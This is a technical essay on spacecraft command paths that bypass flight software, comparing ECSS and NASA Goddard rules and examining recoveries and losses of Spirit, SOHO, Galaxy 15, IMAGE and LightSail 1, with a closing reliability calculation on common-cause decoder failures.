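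Similarly, the spacecraft must block forbidden changes between operating modes, such as those it was not designed for, but the ground must be able to force any of them. ECSS gives the example of passivation, the removal of stored energy at the end of a mission. According to a note, when operators force a forbidden change, the requirements on the safety of the spacecraft and its equipment no longer apply, so operators cannot count on the design to protect them from a mistake.

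Only high-priority hardware commands may interrupt a spacecraft's transition to safe mode once it has started. An automatic reconfiguration, unlike one commanded from the ground, must not leave fault protection disabled, except in an ultimate fallback mode after several reconfigurations.

The argument for giving the ground so much authority is that designers cannot foresee every failure, and a protection that responds to a broken sensor can do more damage than the original fault. In its 2008 guide, ECSS warned that a mission could be lost if an onboard mechanism failed and fault protection could not be disabled. The argument against is that operators can be wrong too. A protection they have disabled will not respond to the next fault, and on a distant mission they may learn of that fault hours too late.

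NASA's approach to software safety treats hardware-decoded recovery commands as potentially hazardous. NASA's definition of a hazardous command includes any command that can weaken the control of a hazard identified in the hazard analysis, for instance by removing an inhibit or reducing failure tolerance. A command that disables a watchdog could meet this definition if the analysis relies on the watchdog.

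ECSS limits the danger by requiring at least two separate command actions for any mission-critical function, such as "arm" followed by "fire". It also requires that no telecommand sent at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration can lead to the loss of the mission. But two-step commands are harder to send blind. On the poor link in the earlier example, where each copy has a 20% chance of arriving, one "arm" followed by one "fire" would work 4% of the time. Ten copies of each would work about 80% of the time if the spacecraft stayed armed, compared with 89% for ten copies of a one-step command.

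ECSS does not exempt hardware commands from the two-step rule. A processor reset needs two steps if the mission classes it as mission-critical, perhaps because a reset during an engine burn could ruin the mission. The designers then have to weigh the risk of an accidental reset against the risk of failing to get one through in an emergency.

### What changed in 2025

The 2025 edition cancels and replaces the 2008 one. Much of the older text goes back further, since ECSS described its changes in 2008 as editorial and had published the first issue in 2005. The two editions differ as follows on the points that matter most here:

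| Subject | 2008 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Commands without software | In definitions and a note | Required, directly from the decoder |
| Redundancy for these commands | Separate routes for "vital" telecommands | Redundant, independent hardware for all essential telecommands |
| High-priority telemetry | In a definition and a note | Required, with specified contents |
| Access for commands | Under specified attitude and orbit conditions | At any time, in all modes and phases |
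| Recovery after a long period without commands | No such rule | Required |
| Forcing forbidden mode changes | No such rule | Required |
| No toggles, harmless repeats | Required | Required |
| Disabling fault protection from the ground | Required | Required |

The older edition implied that a bypass existed. Its note on processor failure referred to "a high priority command" for restoring command processing, and it defined a class of vital functions that the ground could command without software. The revision made the bypass an explicit requirement.

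The update probably changed spacecraft less than it changed the text of the standard, because the new rules seem mainly to record established practice. Dynex's 2001 datasheet shows that European manufacturers could already buy a decoder with a built-in pulse unit four years before the standard was first issued. ECSS attributes the update to the experience of European operators and to generic requirements that ESA already used. The new rules could still affect future contracts, because a customer can enforce a requirement more easily than a note.

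The 2025 edition of the ECSS standard, though stricter on some points, has no direct counterpart to two of the 2008 rules. One required an independent fallback, such as a watchdog on a separate unit, in case fault-protection software was unavailable. The other required that a higher-priority telecommand be able to interrupt the transmission of another. The new edition also drops the guide to the consequences of leaving rules out, so mission teams that tailor the standard now have to work out those consequences themselves.

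### Rules outside Europe

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which develops many of the agency's scientific spacecraft, is less prescriptive. Its *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) are meant to set out basic principles without dictating how to implement them. Projects do not have to copy the rules into their own requirements, but Goddard expects them to explain deviations to senior engineers.

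Under the closest rule, all spacecraft should be designed to prevent the loss of "command authority and command integrity". A note gives examples of what to avoid, including the ability to turn off the command receiver or power down the whole spacecraft. If a spacecraft can enter a temporary state in which it cannot receive commands, it should be able to leave that state by itself.

Goddard's rule on command authority has the same aim as the European rules but leaves the method open. Goddard's systems and electrical engineering rules neither require commands that bypass flight software nor list the functions such commands should control. A spacecraft could follow the command authority rule by relying on watchdogs and automatic switching, with no hardware-decoded commands.

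NASA Goddard also asks for less on telemetry. Operators on the ground should be able to tell from telemetry that a power-on reset has occurred, but not necessarily while it is happening. In another rule, Goddard asks for a basic set of health measurements over direct wires, independent of the telemetry system. These resemble high-priority telemetry but are for test equipment on the ground before launch.

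NASA Goddard has softened its wording, while the European wording has become firmer. Goddard's 2016 edition used "shall" in the rule on command authority and called for tests against likely losses of the command link. A separate rule prohibited switching off the command receiver during normal flight operations, though fault protection could still do so in defined scenarios. A ground command to switch it off had to be treated as critical. The 2025 edition uses "should" and drops the separate rule, but still lists turning off the receiver among its examples of what to avoid.

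Japanese requirements are harder to judge. JAXA's *MMX Component Telemetry and Command Design Criteria* (2017) covers components for the Japanese space agency's Martian Moons eXploration mission. Its main chapters describe an onboard network that connects the spacecraft's control computer to each component, but contain no rule on commands that bypass the computer. Most of those chapters were still placeholders, to be completed during later design work, so the omission is weak evidence about the finished spacecraft and even weaker evidence about other Japanese missions.

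Spacecraft can have this hardware even when no rule requires it. New Horizons has a critical command decoder, and *Spacecraft and instrument Level-0 command and data handling subsystem* describes other equipment of this kind. In the United States, a mission's own design documents are therefore a better guide than Goddard's general rules to whether it has a hardware-decoded command path.

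## The Spirit rover in 2004

On 21 January 2004, NASA's rover Spirit, which had landed on Mars less than three weeks earlier, stopped sending usable data. Its computer soon began resetting repeatedly. Engineers regained control on 24 January with the help of a hardware-decoded command that set a few bits for the flight software to read the next time it started. The command did not reset the computer, cut its power or switch to a spare.

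The fullest account is *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* by Reeves and Neilson (2005). Glenn Reeves was the flight software architect for Spirit and its twin, Opportunity, and Tracy Neilson led the work on fault protection. They count time in sols, Martian days of 24 hours and 37 minutes. The trouble began on Sol 18. All clock times are local solar time at the rover.

### A fault that start-up recreated

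Spirit kept its science and engineering data as files in flash memory, which holds its contents without power. The software that managed these files came with a commercial operating system. To work faster, the software used the computer's working memory to store a map of every directory and file, which it rebuilt from flash memory at each start-up.

Because of a design flaw in the file system, operators could delete thousands of files without recovering any working memory. Deleting a file only changed the first character of its name to a special marker. This freed the file's space in flash but left its entry in the map. New files could reuse old entries, so the map's size depended on the largest number of files that each directory had ever held.

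Two wrong settings turned this flaw into a crisis. The map started with 256 kilobytes, and the first setting let it keep taking 256-kilobyte blocks from the computer's free memory without limit. The second made the memory manager silently suspend any task that requested memory after free memory ran out. The manager should have refused the request, so that only one file operation failed. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) names the settings as the cause, while Reeves and Neilson call the file software's design the root cause and the settings aggravating errors.

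On Sol 18, a test of a mirror motor created many new files of motion data. The map needed more memory but none was left, so the memory manager suspended the task writing the files. A health monitor that continuously checked for suspended tasks detected it and forced a reset.

A reset clears many software faults, but not this one, because the cause was in the flash memory. At start-up the software read all the directories again, rebuilt the oversized map and used up the free memory. The next attempt to create a file led to another suspended task and another reset.

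The developers had known that the map could grow. They planned to measure its growth during testing and adjust the settings accordingly, but the project went from concept to launch in three years and they never finished this work. Data from one rehearsal showed a steady fall in free memory, but nobody analysed this until after the failure. Many of the surplus files dated from the flight to Mars, when the rover ran an older version of the software. According to a press account that Information Security News reposted, the team had sent up a program on Sol 15 to remove the old directories, but only one of its two parts arrived.

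### Why the batteries ran down

When Spirit's software detected a severe error during start-up, it delayed the reset to give ground controllers time to intervene. It waited 15 minutes after each of the first two errors and 60 minutes after the third, then repeated the pattern. During these delays the rover could process commands and open radio sessions. The rover also alternated between two stored copies of the flight software with each reset, but this did not help because both copies had to read the same directories.

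The pattern averages one reset every half hour, so Spirit would have reset about 70 times between the early morning of Sol 19, when the loop probably began, and the late morning of Sol 20. Mission manager Jennifer Trosper gave a similar figure, 77 resets over two nights, in Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004).

Controllers first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia, then suspected the antenna. On Sol 18 Spirit answered commands for a "beep", a short radio signal without data, but failed to send data in full sessions. The software created a summary file for every full session but not for a beep, so only full sessions ran into the memory fault. On Sol 20 the rover sent 11 identical data frames because the task that prepared new frames was blocked and the transmitter kept repeating the last one. Shortly before noon, a session happened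 to fall within a 60-minute delay, ran to completion and revealed the resets.

By then Spirit was also short of power. The rover ran on solar panels and batteries, and normally switched off most of its electronics in the afternoon. The suspended task still held a lock that gave it sole use of the file system. The shutdown software needed that lock to stop file system activity before cutting the power and, with no time limit, waited indefinitely. On Sol 20 the team commanded a shutdown, and the signal ended on schedule. Fifty minutes later they commanded a beep and received it, which showed that the rover was awake, because a sleeping rover would have ignored the command.

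The team then tried to cancel Spirit's evening radio sessions to save energy, but Earth had already set below the Martian horizon. The relay orbiters turned off their beacons overnight so that Spirit would not transmit to them. When the batteries ran low, fault protection in the flight software also tried to shut the rover down, and failed in the same way. Some time between 4:28 and 6:15 on Sol 21, a separate circuit on the battery charger board disconnected the batteries, which finally turned the electronics off. The clock drew power directly from the batteries, so it kept running.

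### The crippled-mode command

Telemetry from Sol 20 had narrowed the possible causes. A damaged copy of the flight software was unlikely, since the rover was alternating between two copies. None of the data stored in flash memory were arriving, which suggested a problem with that memory or the software that used it. The team therefore planned to put Spirit into "crippled mode" as soon as Earth rose on Sol 21.

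Reeves and Neilson describe the crippled-mode command as one of a few that hardware alone processed, and an earlier version of their paper specifies that this was the command decoding hardware. The hardware only set individual bits in a register, a small store that the software could read. The flight software checked the register each time it started. If the bits were set, it ignored the file system in flash and created an empty one in working memory under the same name. An empty file system needs only a small map, so start-up could finish. The other programs located files by the file system's name, so they ran unchanged.

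Trosper told reporters that the command "bypasses the software". It did reach the register without going through the software, but the start-up software still had to read the bits and act on them.

The team sent the command repeatedly from 8:30 to 11:08, which carried little risk because setting a bit that is already set changes nothing. The rover's receiver had no power until sunlight on the solar panels woke the rover at 8:57, so any copies that arrived before then were lost. An unpowered receiver also kept commands from reaching SOHO, a solar observatory that went silent in 1998.

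A session planned for 9:35 did not take place. At 11:00 Spirit made contact at the time and slow data rate prescribed by its low-power response, from which the team could tell what had happened overnight. Eight minutes later they commanded a faster session and a reset, which was needed because the software read the register only at start-up. Project manager Pete Theisinger said that day that the rover then returned an hour of data at 120 bits per second and that the hourly reboots had stopped (Rayl, 2004, *Mars Rover Spirit Upgraded from "Critical" to "Serious"*). At 12:20 the team commanded a 24-hour shutdown. Spirit did not respond to two later commands for a beep, as expected if it had shut down.

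### Eleven more sols

The bits in the register survived a reset but not a loss of power. Spirit switched off every night, so every morning it started up in the faulty state and the team had to put it back into crippled mode. Spaceflight Now's *Bogged down software could explain Spirit's ailment* reported that the team did this on 25 January, the day after the first success. In the meantime, early-morning sessions with the orbiters were useless because the rover rebooted 15 minutes after waking and controllers could not reach it before Earth rose.

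Another setting on the same rover did survive the night. *Operational Modification of the Mars Exploration Rovers Flight Software*, by Greco and Snyder, describes a latching relay that the ground could command to select which copy of the flight software the rover tried first at power-on. The designers had made the choice of file system temporary. A mistaken command would therefore be cleared overnight, but in January 2004 the team lost part of every day because the setting did not last.

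In crippled mode, Spirit's software avoided the file system, so the engineers had to invent ways of extracting evidence from it. On Sol 27 they deleted many obsolete files together with their directories. Removing a whole directory also removed its deleted entries, so this did shrink the map. Spirit then started normally from flash. Spaceflight Now's *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble* (2004) quoted mission manager Mark Adler on 1 February saying that the rover was still starting normally.

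The many failed operations had corrupted some of the remaining data, however, so the team decided to erase the flash memory completely. This was risky because part of each stored copy of the flight software was also in the flash memory. On Sol 32 the team put the rover into crippled mode again and copied the flight software into working memory as a backup. A command sequence then erased the flash memory in small pieces. It checked both stored software copies after each piece and would have stopped at the first error. The rover formatted a new file system at its next normal start-up, and science resumed on Sol 33.

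### What each mechanism contributed

Crippled mode gets most of the credit for the rescue, but it was one of several mechanisms that the team needed:

| Mechanism | What carried it out | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Crippled-mode command | Hardware set the bits; start-up software acted on them | Ended the reset loop and allowed a normal shutdown |
| Delayed resets | Flight software | Left periods in which commands and radio sessions could work |
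| Battery protection | Separate hardware | Turned off the electronics when every software shutdown had failed |
| Autonomous radio sessions | Flight software | Showed by their timing and data rate which fault response had run |
| Ordinary commands | Flight software | Obtained the first telemetry; later deleted files and erased the flash |

The battery circuit is the clearest example of hardware working where software had failed. It needed no command from Earth, and none could have reached the rover because Earth was below the horizon. Without the circuit, the batteries might have drained completely.

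The autonomous sessions helped the team diagnose faults even when they carried no data. Spirit was designed to start most radio contact itself, and each fault response moved the sessions to particular times and rates. On Sol 19, the rover responded to a command sent at 7.8125 bits per second, a rate it would have switched to only after a major fault, so the team knew that more than a simple reset had occurred. A reset had erased the software's record of where the main antenna was pointing, and at the next planned session the software declared a radio fault.

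### Acting directly and setting a flag

A pulse command acts directly, whatever state the software is in, whereas Spirit's command only set a flag for the software.

Controllers recovered NASA's next Mars rover, Curiosity, by bypassing its flight software. In February 2013, about 200 sols into the mission, a faulty flash chip caused several software tasks to hang, and the main computer could no longer turn itself off to let the batteries recharge. The watchdog timers should have forced a reboot, but they never ran out. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, an entry in NASA's collection of lessons from its missions, the rover could have lost power within three to six days. Controllers commanded a switch to the backup computer within 16 hours of the first error message. The entry attributes the recovery partly to the availability of hardware commands for this switch, and recommends that future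 missions have a minimum set of hardware commands.

Direct action is more dependable, but it would have done little for Spirit on its own. A hardware reset would have repeated what the health monitor was already doing every half hour. Switching software copies would not have helped either, since the rover had already alternated between them without recovering. Spirit needed a different kind of start-up, which only software could provide. The direct command worked on Curiosity partly because the backup computer had its own flash memory with working chips. Engineers still worried about relying on that computer because it used the same memory design and software.

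If Spirit's software had failed before it checked the register, the flag bits would have had no effect. They would also have had no effect if the damage had been in the part of the flash memory that held the flight software, because crippled mode bypassed the file system but still used the memory chips.

### Would Spirit have been lost without it?

Reeves and Neilson think that without crippled mode the mission "may well have been lost". They trace the idea to Mars Pathfinder, the NASA lander that reached Mars in 1997, whose flight software team Reeves had also led. Theisinger said in January 2004 that the team had only just coined the name, but principal investigator Steve Squyres later dated the name to the early days of the rovers' development. They seem to disagree only about the name. Reeves told Rayl (2004, *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*) that his team had built in the mechanism during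 design because they anticipated a situation like this one.

There are good reasons to take their view of the danger seriously. Ordinary commands to delete files would have needed the file system, which was locked. New flight software could not practically be sent either. Greco and Snyder put a complete replacement at about 8 megabytes, and at the emergency rate of 7.8125 bits per second, a 60-minute delay would let through about 3.5 kilobytes. The batteries were also draining because the rover could not switch itself off.

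It is less clear that the command had to be decoded in hardware. Spirit's software was still accepting ordinary commands during the delays, and the team used them on each of the first three sols to obtain beeps or telemetry. An ordinary command that set the same bits might also have worked. Hardware decoding did make success more likely, because the team did not have to guess when the software would be ready. On Sol 20 they had lost several ordinary commands when a reset occurred during a transmission. The case is therefore strong evidence for having a way to start up without stored data, but weaker evidence that the command to do so should be decoded in hardware. A computer that crashed before it could process any command would have been a harder test of hardware decoding.

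This evidence comes from one incident, and mostly from engineers who were judging a system they had helped to build. They acknowledge their own mistakes, and telemetry supports their account of the fault. Their belief that the rover would have been lost without hardware-decoded commands is an expert opinion that nobody could test.

### Changes after the rescue

New flight software in April 2004 removed several of the weaknesses that the incident had exposed:

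- At start-up it cleared out the entries of deleted files before building the map.
- After multiple resets it entered crippled mode by itself, without a command from Earth.
- It also checked a bit in a register that kept its contents without power, so that the team could make crippled mode permanent if necessary.
- The shutdown software stopped waiting for the file system after a limited time.
- If a shutdown still failed, the rover's hardware alarm clock acted as a second watchdog and forced the power off and on again. At night the rover would then stay off until sunrise.

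The engineers deliberately left one fault in place. The proper correction was to give the file map a fixed amount of memory, but they feared that this would expose other untested behaviour when the space ran out. Thorough testing would have delayed the whole update, and the rovers had a limited life. The engineers relied instead on operating rules, which required controllers to stop all science and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes and to delete data within 24 hours of receiving them, rather than 48 hours.

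Opportunity later used the same mode for months at a time. In 2014 its ageing flash memory began causing frequent errors and reboots, and reformatting it twice did not solve the problem. *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* (Rayl, 2015) reported that the rover worked in crippled mode from December. It could still drive and make observations, but it had to transmit each day's data before shutting down for the night because its working memory lost everything when the power went off. In March 2015, according to JPL's *NASA Reformats Memory of Longest Running Mars Rover*, the team installed software that avoided the worst of the seven flash memory banks, and the rover resumed using flash. The six remaining banks could hold more data than the rover had needed to store on all but a few days since landing.

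## Cases in which the path was missing, unpowered or not enough

Spirit's receiver and command decoder worked whenever the rover had power, and sunlight woke it every morning. Other spacecraft have lost something that hardware-decoded commands depend on. The best documented case is SOHO, which went silent in 1998.

### How SOHO lost the Sun

SOHO is a joint ESA and NASA observatory that observes the Sun from an orbit about 1.5 million km from Earth. Its solar panels have to face the Sun, and it lost that orientation over the course of five and a half hours on 24 and 25 June 1998. The NASA/ESA Investigation Board (1998) found nothing wrong on board before the loss, which it attributed to errors made on the ground.

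Three gyroscopes measured SOHO's roll, its rotation about the axis that points at the Sun. The spacecraft's emergency mode, in which analogue circuits point it at the Sun without the attitude computer, relied on gyro A. Gyro B detected excessive rotation, and gyro C sent its measurements to the computer. The operations team had rewritten some command procedures to save time and reduce wear on the gyros. One rewritten procedure stopped gyro A but omitted the command that would let onboard software restart it in an emergency. Another left gyro B on a setting that made its roll-rate readings 20 times too high.

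Gyro B's false reading triggered the emergency mode at 23:16 Universal Time. The operators corrected gyro B's setting but did not notice that gyro A had stopped. They began the normal recovery, which gave control to the attitude computer. The computer corrected gyro A's output for a known drift. Because the stopped gyro was measuring nothing, the correction alone looked like a slow roll. The computer fired thrusters to cancel this apparent roll, which set the spacecraft rolling. Gyro B, now working correctly, triggered the emergency mode again at 02:35.

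Gyro A now showed no rotation and gyro B showed rapid rotation. The operators quickly decided that gyro B was faulty, switched it off and began another recovery. The computer resumed firing the thrusters, and this time the spin went unchecked until the spacecraft was pointing more than five degrees away from the Sun. The emergency mode then came on for a third time, at 04:38, but it could not control a spacecraft turning at about seven degrees per second. Telemetry ended less than six minutes later.

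According to the board, checking whether gyro A was spinning at any time during the emergency would have prevented the loss. The team had time to check, because the emergency mode could keep SOHO safe for at least 48 hours. They had taken a similar shortcut in March 1998, which led to a second emergency but no lasting damage, and the board thought this had given them false confidence.

The commands reached the spacecraft and worked, including the one that switched off the healthy gyro, so a better command path would not have prevented any of this.

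### Six weeks of silence

SOHO's two batteries were full when contact ended, but they could not supply enough current to run the radio and the data-handling equipment. *SOHO's Recovery*, by Vandenbussche, the head of the recovery team, reports that only one battery was connected to the main power line, with a limit of 14.5 amperes, when two should have supplied up to 50. Three of the four regulators that let the batteries discharge had switched themselves off between January 1997 and May 1998, and nobody had noticed.

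SOHO was expected to settle into a spin around its Z-axis, which is perpendicular to the direction its solar panels face. With that axis pointing roughly at the Sun, the panels were nearly edge-on to the light. SOHO's motion around the Sun changed the angle by about one degree a day, so the panels would gradually receive more sunlight. About 90 days after the loss, they would face the Sun for half of each rotation. The team could not wait much longer than that, because after mid-November the uncorrected orbit would diverge quickly and SOHO would eventually escape into an orbit around the Sun.

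The operators kept sending commands for at least 12 hours a day. By mid-July, according to NASA's *Recovery Updates* (1998), ground stations were transmitting to receiver 2 across a 50-kilohertz range in steps of one kilohertz, presumably because nobody knew which frequency a very cold receiver would respond to. On 23 July the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a radar signal towards SOHO, and a NASA antenna in California picked up the echo. SOHO was where the team expected it and was turning about once a minute.

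On 3 August, after another change to the command sequence, ground stations detected SOHO's carrier, the plain radio signal to which a transmitter normally adds data, in bursts of 2 to 10 seconds. ESA explained that the bursts were short because onboard power rose and fell as the spacecraft's rotation moved the solar panels in and out of shadow. Measurements a week later showed that the spin axis was 36.7 degrees from the Sun. At that angle, the panels would have received at most about 60% of full sunlight, and none for about half of each turn.

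The successful commands to SOHO went through receiver 2, whose antenna was on the side facing Earth. Attempts over the following days through the antenna on the opposite side failed. The spare receiver was of little use while its antenna faced away from Earth.

Geometry may not have been the spare receiver's only problem. On 1 September the second antenna carried a signal from transmitter 1 to Earth for about 1 minute 45 seconds. The next day, receiver 1 failed to lock on to a signal from the ground through the same antenna, and it failed twice more on 12 September. On 25 September it locked through the main dish. According to Olive's *SOHO spacecraft operations* (2025), receiver 1 still needs a slow sweep of the ground's transmitting frequency before it locks. It is unclear whether this is the same weakness or a later one, but an operator unaware of it could easily mistake a working receiver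 for a failed one.

### Ten hours of one command

The bursts were too short for ground controllers to decode any telemetry, so the team wanted to charge a battery first and run the transmitter from it. Several attempts failed. Battery experts in Europe then worked out that below 20 volts there was too little power to hold the charge regulator in its "on" position, and charging stopped each time the regulator switched off.

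The operators solved the problem by sending "charge regulator on", a command that was safe to repeat, over and over for ten hours on 8 August, during which SOHO turned about 680 times. They then connected battery 2 to the main power line and switched on telemetry. They received seven frames of data before switching telemetry off after about a minute to save energy. NASA logged the battery voltage as 42 volts, compared with a normal 46.8.

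The seven frames showed that the data-handling unit, its command decoder and one complete set of radio equipment still worked. More telemetry the next day included instrument temperatures. The solar panels were in sunlight for only part of each rotation, so the batteries gained charge only if SOHO used less than 67 watts on average. Sending telemetry used at least 105 watts, so the team had to ration it.

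### Were these hardware-decoded commands?

Neither Vandenbussche's account nor NASA's log identifies which commands SOHO's circuits decoded without software. Vandenbussche's earlier article on the design, *The SOHO Spacecraft* (1995), describes the central onboard software as having a "pivotal role" in several functions, including managing telecommands. The attitude computer's software also processed telecommands. At least some of SOHO's commands therefore depended on software.

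Circumstantial evidence suggests that the early recovery commands did not go through the flight computer. The batteries could charge for about 45% of each 53-second rotation, or roughly 24 seconds. If the computer lost power during the dark part of each rotation, it would have had to restart and be ready for a command within that time. A pulse unit has no operating system to start, so it could have acted almost at once. But a simple flight computer of the 1990s may also have started quickly enough. Some essential equipment also had a different kind of current limiter, which may have kept it running at lower voltages.

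Software was certainly running once the batteries held some charge, and the team changed the data-handling software to switch on heaters only when the solar panels could power them. SOHO is strong evidence for the value of durable receivers and decoders, and of commands that operators can repeat safely. Hardware decoding may have saved the mission, but SOHO's recovery doesn't prove that it did.

### The emergency mode that failed and then worked

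SOHO's emergency mode avoids the attitude computer, as a hardware-decoded command does, but it is a control loop rather than a single action. Its circuits continuously read sensors and fire thrusters, and onboard fault detection can start it without a command from the ground.

The hard-wired loop relied on gyro A for roll control, but restarting gyro A required a software function that the ground had left disabled. The circuits could not make up for the missing measurement, and by the third emergency the spacecraft was spinning far faster than engineers had designed the circuits to handle.

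In September the same mode completed the rescue. The team first had to thaw the hydrazine fuel. They estimated that at least 48 of the 200 kg had frozen. The tank alone took 275 hours of heating, with breaks to recharge the batteries. On 16 September they used the thrusters to slow SOHO's rotation to 0.86 degrees per second, then triggered the emergency mode without its roll control. SOHO locked on to the Sun in four minutes, and the operators corrected the remaining roll from the ground.

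Hardware made SOHO's recovery possible, and the spacecraft returned to normal operation on 25 September 1998. All 12 instruments survived temperatures that had ranged from about 100°C to below −120°C. Two of the three gyros no longer worked, and the third failed in December. By February 1999, new attitude software let the spacecraft operate without gyros. Olive's 2025 status report also lists the Sun-pointing anomaly detectors as failed, with onboard software monitoring in their place.

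### Galaxy 15: power without commands

The television satellite Galaxy 15, which Orbital Sciences built for the operator Intelsat, stopped responding to commands on 5 April 2010, but its broadcasting equipment stayed on. Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without success, according to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15*. The satellite drifted east among others that used the same frequencies.

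The fault on Galaxy 15 was in the baseband equipment, the electronics that handle commands and telemetry between the radio and the rest of the satellite. In January 2011, SpaceNews reported Intelsat's explanation that an electrostatic discharge had disabled components there and disrupted the onboard software. Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* traced the problem more specifically to firmware, the built-in software of a device, in the command and telemetry subsystems.

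Intelsat ruled out solar activity as a cause. In a presentation, Denig et al. (2010) pointed to a large disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field 48 minutes before the failure, which sharply increased the particles that can charge a satellite. They also described solar activity that day as unremarkable, which is consistent with Intelsat's account. Neither account establishes what caused the discharge.

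Engineers expected Galaxy 15 to recover by losing power. Clark (2010) explained in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* that the satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that keep it pointed at Earth, would eventually reach their limit. The satellite would then turn away, its batteries would drain and its electronics would reset. Engineers first expected this in August, but it happened on 23 December, 262 days after the failure. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* reported that the command unit reset "as it was designed to do" and that the satellite soon began accepting commands.

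The fault persisted because the power system kept working. If the solar panels had failed in April, the command unit would have reset months earlier.

The published accounts do not mention a hardware-decoded reset. A reset that passed through the locked command unit would have failed too. A separate decoder, connected directly to the receiver and able to cut the command unit's power, would probably have ended the problem in April, because a loss of power eventually cleared it. A timer that restarted the unit after a few days of silence could have done the same without a command.

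Intelsat and Orbital did add a timer, but for a narrower purpose. Their new software was meant to switch off the broadcasting equipment if certain commands from the ground did not arrive for 21 days. It was also meant to keep the satellite responsive after a similar discharge. If the timer had been in place from the beginning, the transmissions would have stopped in late April 2010. Instead, Intelsat had to reroute signals while the satellite drifted past others on 15 occasions, twice within 0.4 degrees. Interference remained small, and Intelsat put the cost at probably less than $1 million. But the drift also interrupted a navigation service for air traffic in Alaska.

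### The same satellite in 2022

Galaxy 15 failed in a similar way 12 years later. Intelsat lost the command and telemetry links on 10 August 2022, according to its notice to the US communications regulator, quoted in *Intelsat's Galaxy 15 goes rogue* (Forrester, 2022). It regained command "via an alternative path" on 14 August, but the next day its commands no longer got through.

This time Intelsat did blame space weather. It told Via Satellite for *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022) that both baseband units had probably locked up, which would make this a common-cause failure. Since the satellite had two units, either both had also locked up in 2010 or nothing on board had switched to the working one.

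The alternative path worked briefly, so the receiving equipment had not failed completely. Without knowing what that path consisted of, it is hard to say whether a hardware-decoded reset would have done better. Two identical reset circuits might also have locked up together. A circuit of a different design, or a simple power cut on a timer, would have been more likely to work.

The broadcasting equipment stopped transmitting on 31 August. Intelsat said it had muted the equipment, but Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) attributed the shutdown to the automatic timer. The date fits the timer because it is exactly 21 days after the first loss of contact. The four-day recovery makes this explanation less certain, because commands on 14 August could have restarted the count. If the timer was responsible, it removed the main danger to other satellites without needing a working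 receiver, decoder or spare.

### IMAGE: a receiver behind a tripped switch

IMAGE, a NASA satellite that studied the Earth's magnetosphere, went silent in December 2005. A NASA review board concluded that a solid-state power switch had most likely tripped and cut power to the transponder, the satellite's combined receiver and transmitter.

No command could reach IMAGE's decoding circuits because its receiver had no power. Even a hardware-decoded "transponder on" command would have been useless. Goddard warns in its rules against being able to turn off the command receiver, but IMAGE's switch seems to have tripped without anyone commanding it.

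The board saw one chance of recovery, a long eclipse in 2007 that might drain the satellite's power far enough to reset the switch, much as a drained battery later reset Galaxy 15. NASA heard nothing after that eclipse. In January 2018 an amateur radio observer, Scott Tilley, picked up a signal while looking for another satellite, and NASA confirmed that it came from IMAGE. A later eclipse may have caused the reset, but nobody was monitoring the satellite when it began transmitting again. An onboard timer that switched the transponder's power off and on after a few days without commands could have shortened the silence by years, if the switch still worked.

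### LightSail 1: a reset by chance

LightSail 1's failure comes closest to the kind that hardware-decoded resets are designed to fix. The Planetary Society, an American space-advocacy group, launched this small satellite in May 2015 to test a solar sail. It stopped transmitting two days later. The team traced the problem to the flight software, which crashed when its growing telemetry file reached a certain size.

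Controllers sent reboot commands to LightSail 1, but it did not restart. The commands evidently had to pass through the frozen computer. The team could only hope that a charged particle would upset the electronics and force a restart, as often happens on small satellites. After eight days of silence, the satellite rebooted, probably for that reason, and it unfolded its sail in June.

A reset line from the radio to the computer's power supply, controlled by a simple decoder, would very probably have recovered the satellite within a day. The satellite needed only a restart, and operators would then have had about two days to delete the file before it reached the critical size again. An independent watchdog could have restarted the computer without a command from the ground. A restart alone was not enough for Spirit, because its fault came back each time.

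### Seven conditions

These cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure occurs, because dramatic rescues are more likely to be published. Vandenbussche's article, for example, is subtitled "An Unprecedented Success Story". Routine resets are also underrepresented, because a command that works at the first attempt is rarely written up. Failure statistics include more of the losses but usually give less detail about the cause.

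The cases are more useful for identifying what has to work before a hardware-decoded command can help:

| Condition | Case in which it failed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Power | SOHO, 1998: panels nearly edge-on to the Sun, batteries unable to supply enough current | The changing angle brought more sunlight |
| Antenna geometry | SOHO, August 1998: one antenna faced away from Earth | Commands worked through the other antenna |
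| Receiver | SOHO, September 1998: receiver 1 did not lock on to the ground's signal | The team relied on receiver 2 |
| Decoder | Galaxy 15, 2010: the command unit locked up | A drained battery reset it after 262 days |
| Switch | IMAGE, 2005: a power switch probably tripped and cut off the radio | The satellite was transmitting again by 2018 |
| Healthy spare | Galaxy 15, 2022: both baseband units probably locked up | Command returned briefly by another path |
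| Correct diagnosis | SOHO, June 1998: operators switched off the working gyro | The spacecraft spun out of control |

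## What reliability analysis and failure records show

A short calculation shows how much less a backup helps when a single fault can disable both it and the primary unit. Such a fault probably locked up both of Galaxy 15's baseband units in 2022.

### Two decoders, one cause

Suppose that a spacecraft has two command decoders, that either one is enough, and that each has a 2% chance of failing during the mission. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

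0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each decoder's failures have a cause that disables both. The tenth is an assumption for illustration, not a measured rate. The common causes contribute 0.2%, and each decoder keeps a 1.8% chance of failing on its own:

0.002 + 0.018 × 0.018 ≈ 0.0023, or 0.23%.

That is almost six times the earlier figure, and common causes account for about 86% of it. They also change which improvements are worth paying for:

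| Design | Chance of losing all decoders if failures are independent | The same chance if a tenth are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two decoders | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| Three decoders | 0.0008% | 0.20% |
| Two decoders, each half as likely to fail | 0.01% | 0.11% |

A third identical decoder helps very little, because an event that disables two will usually disable all three. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, would help more. With two decoders, it would reduce the probability that both fail to 0.14%.

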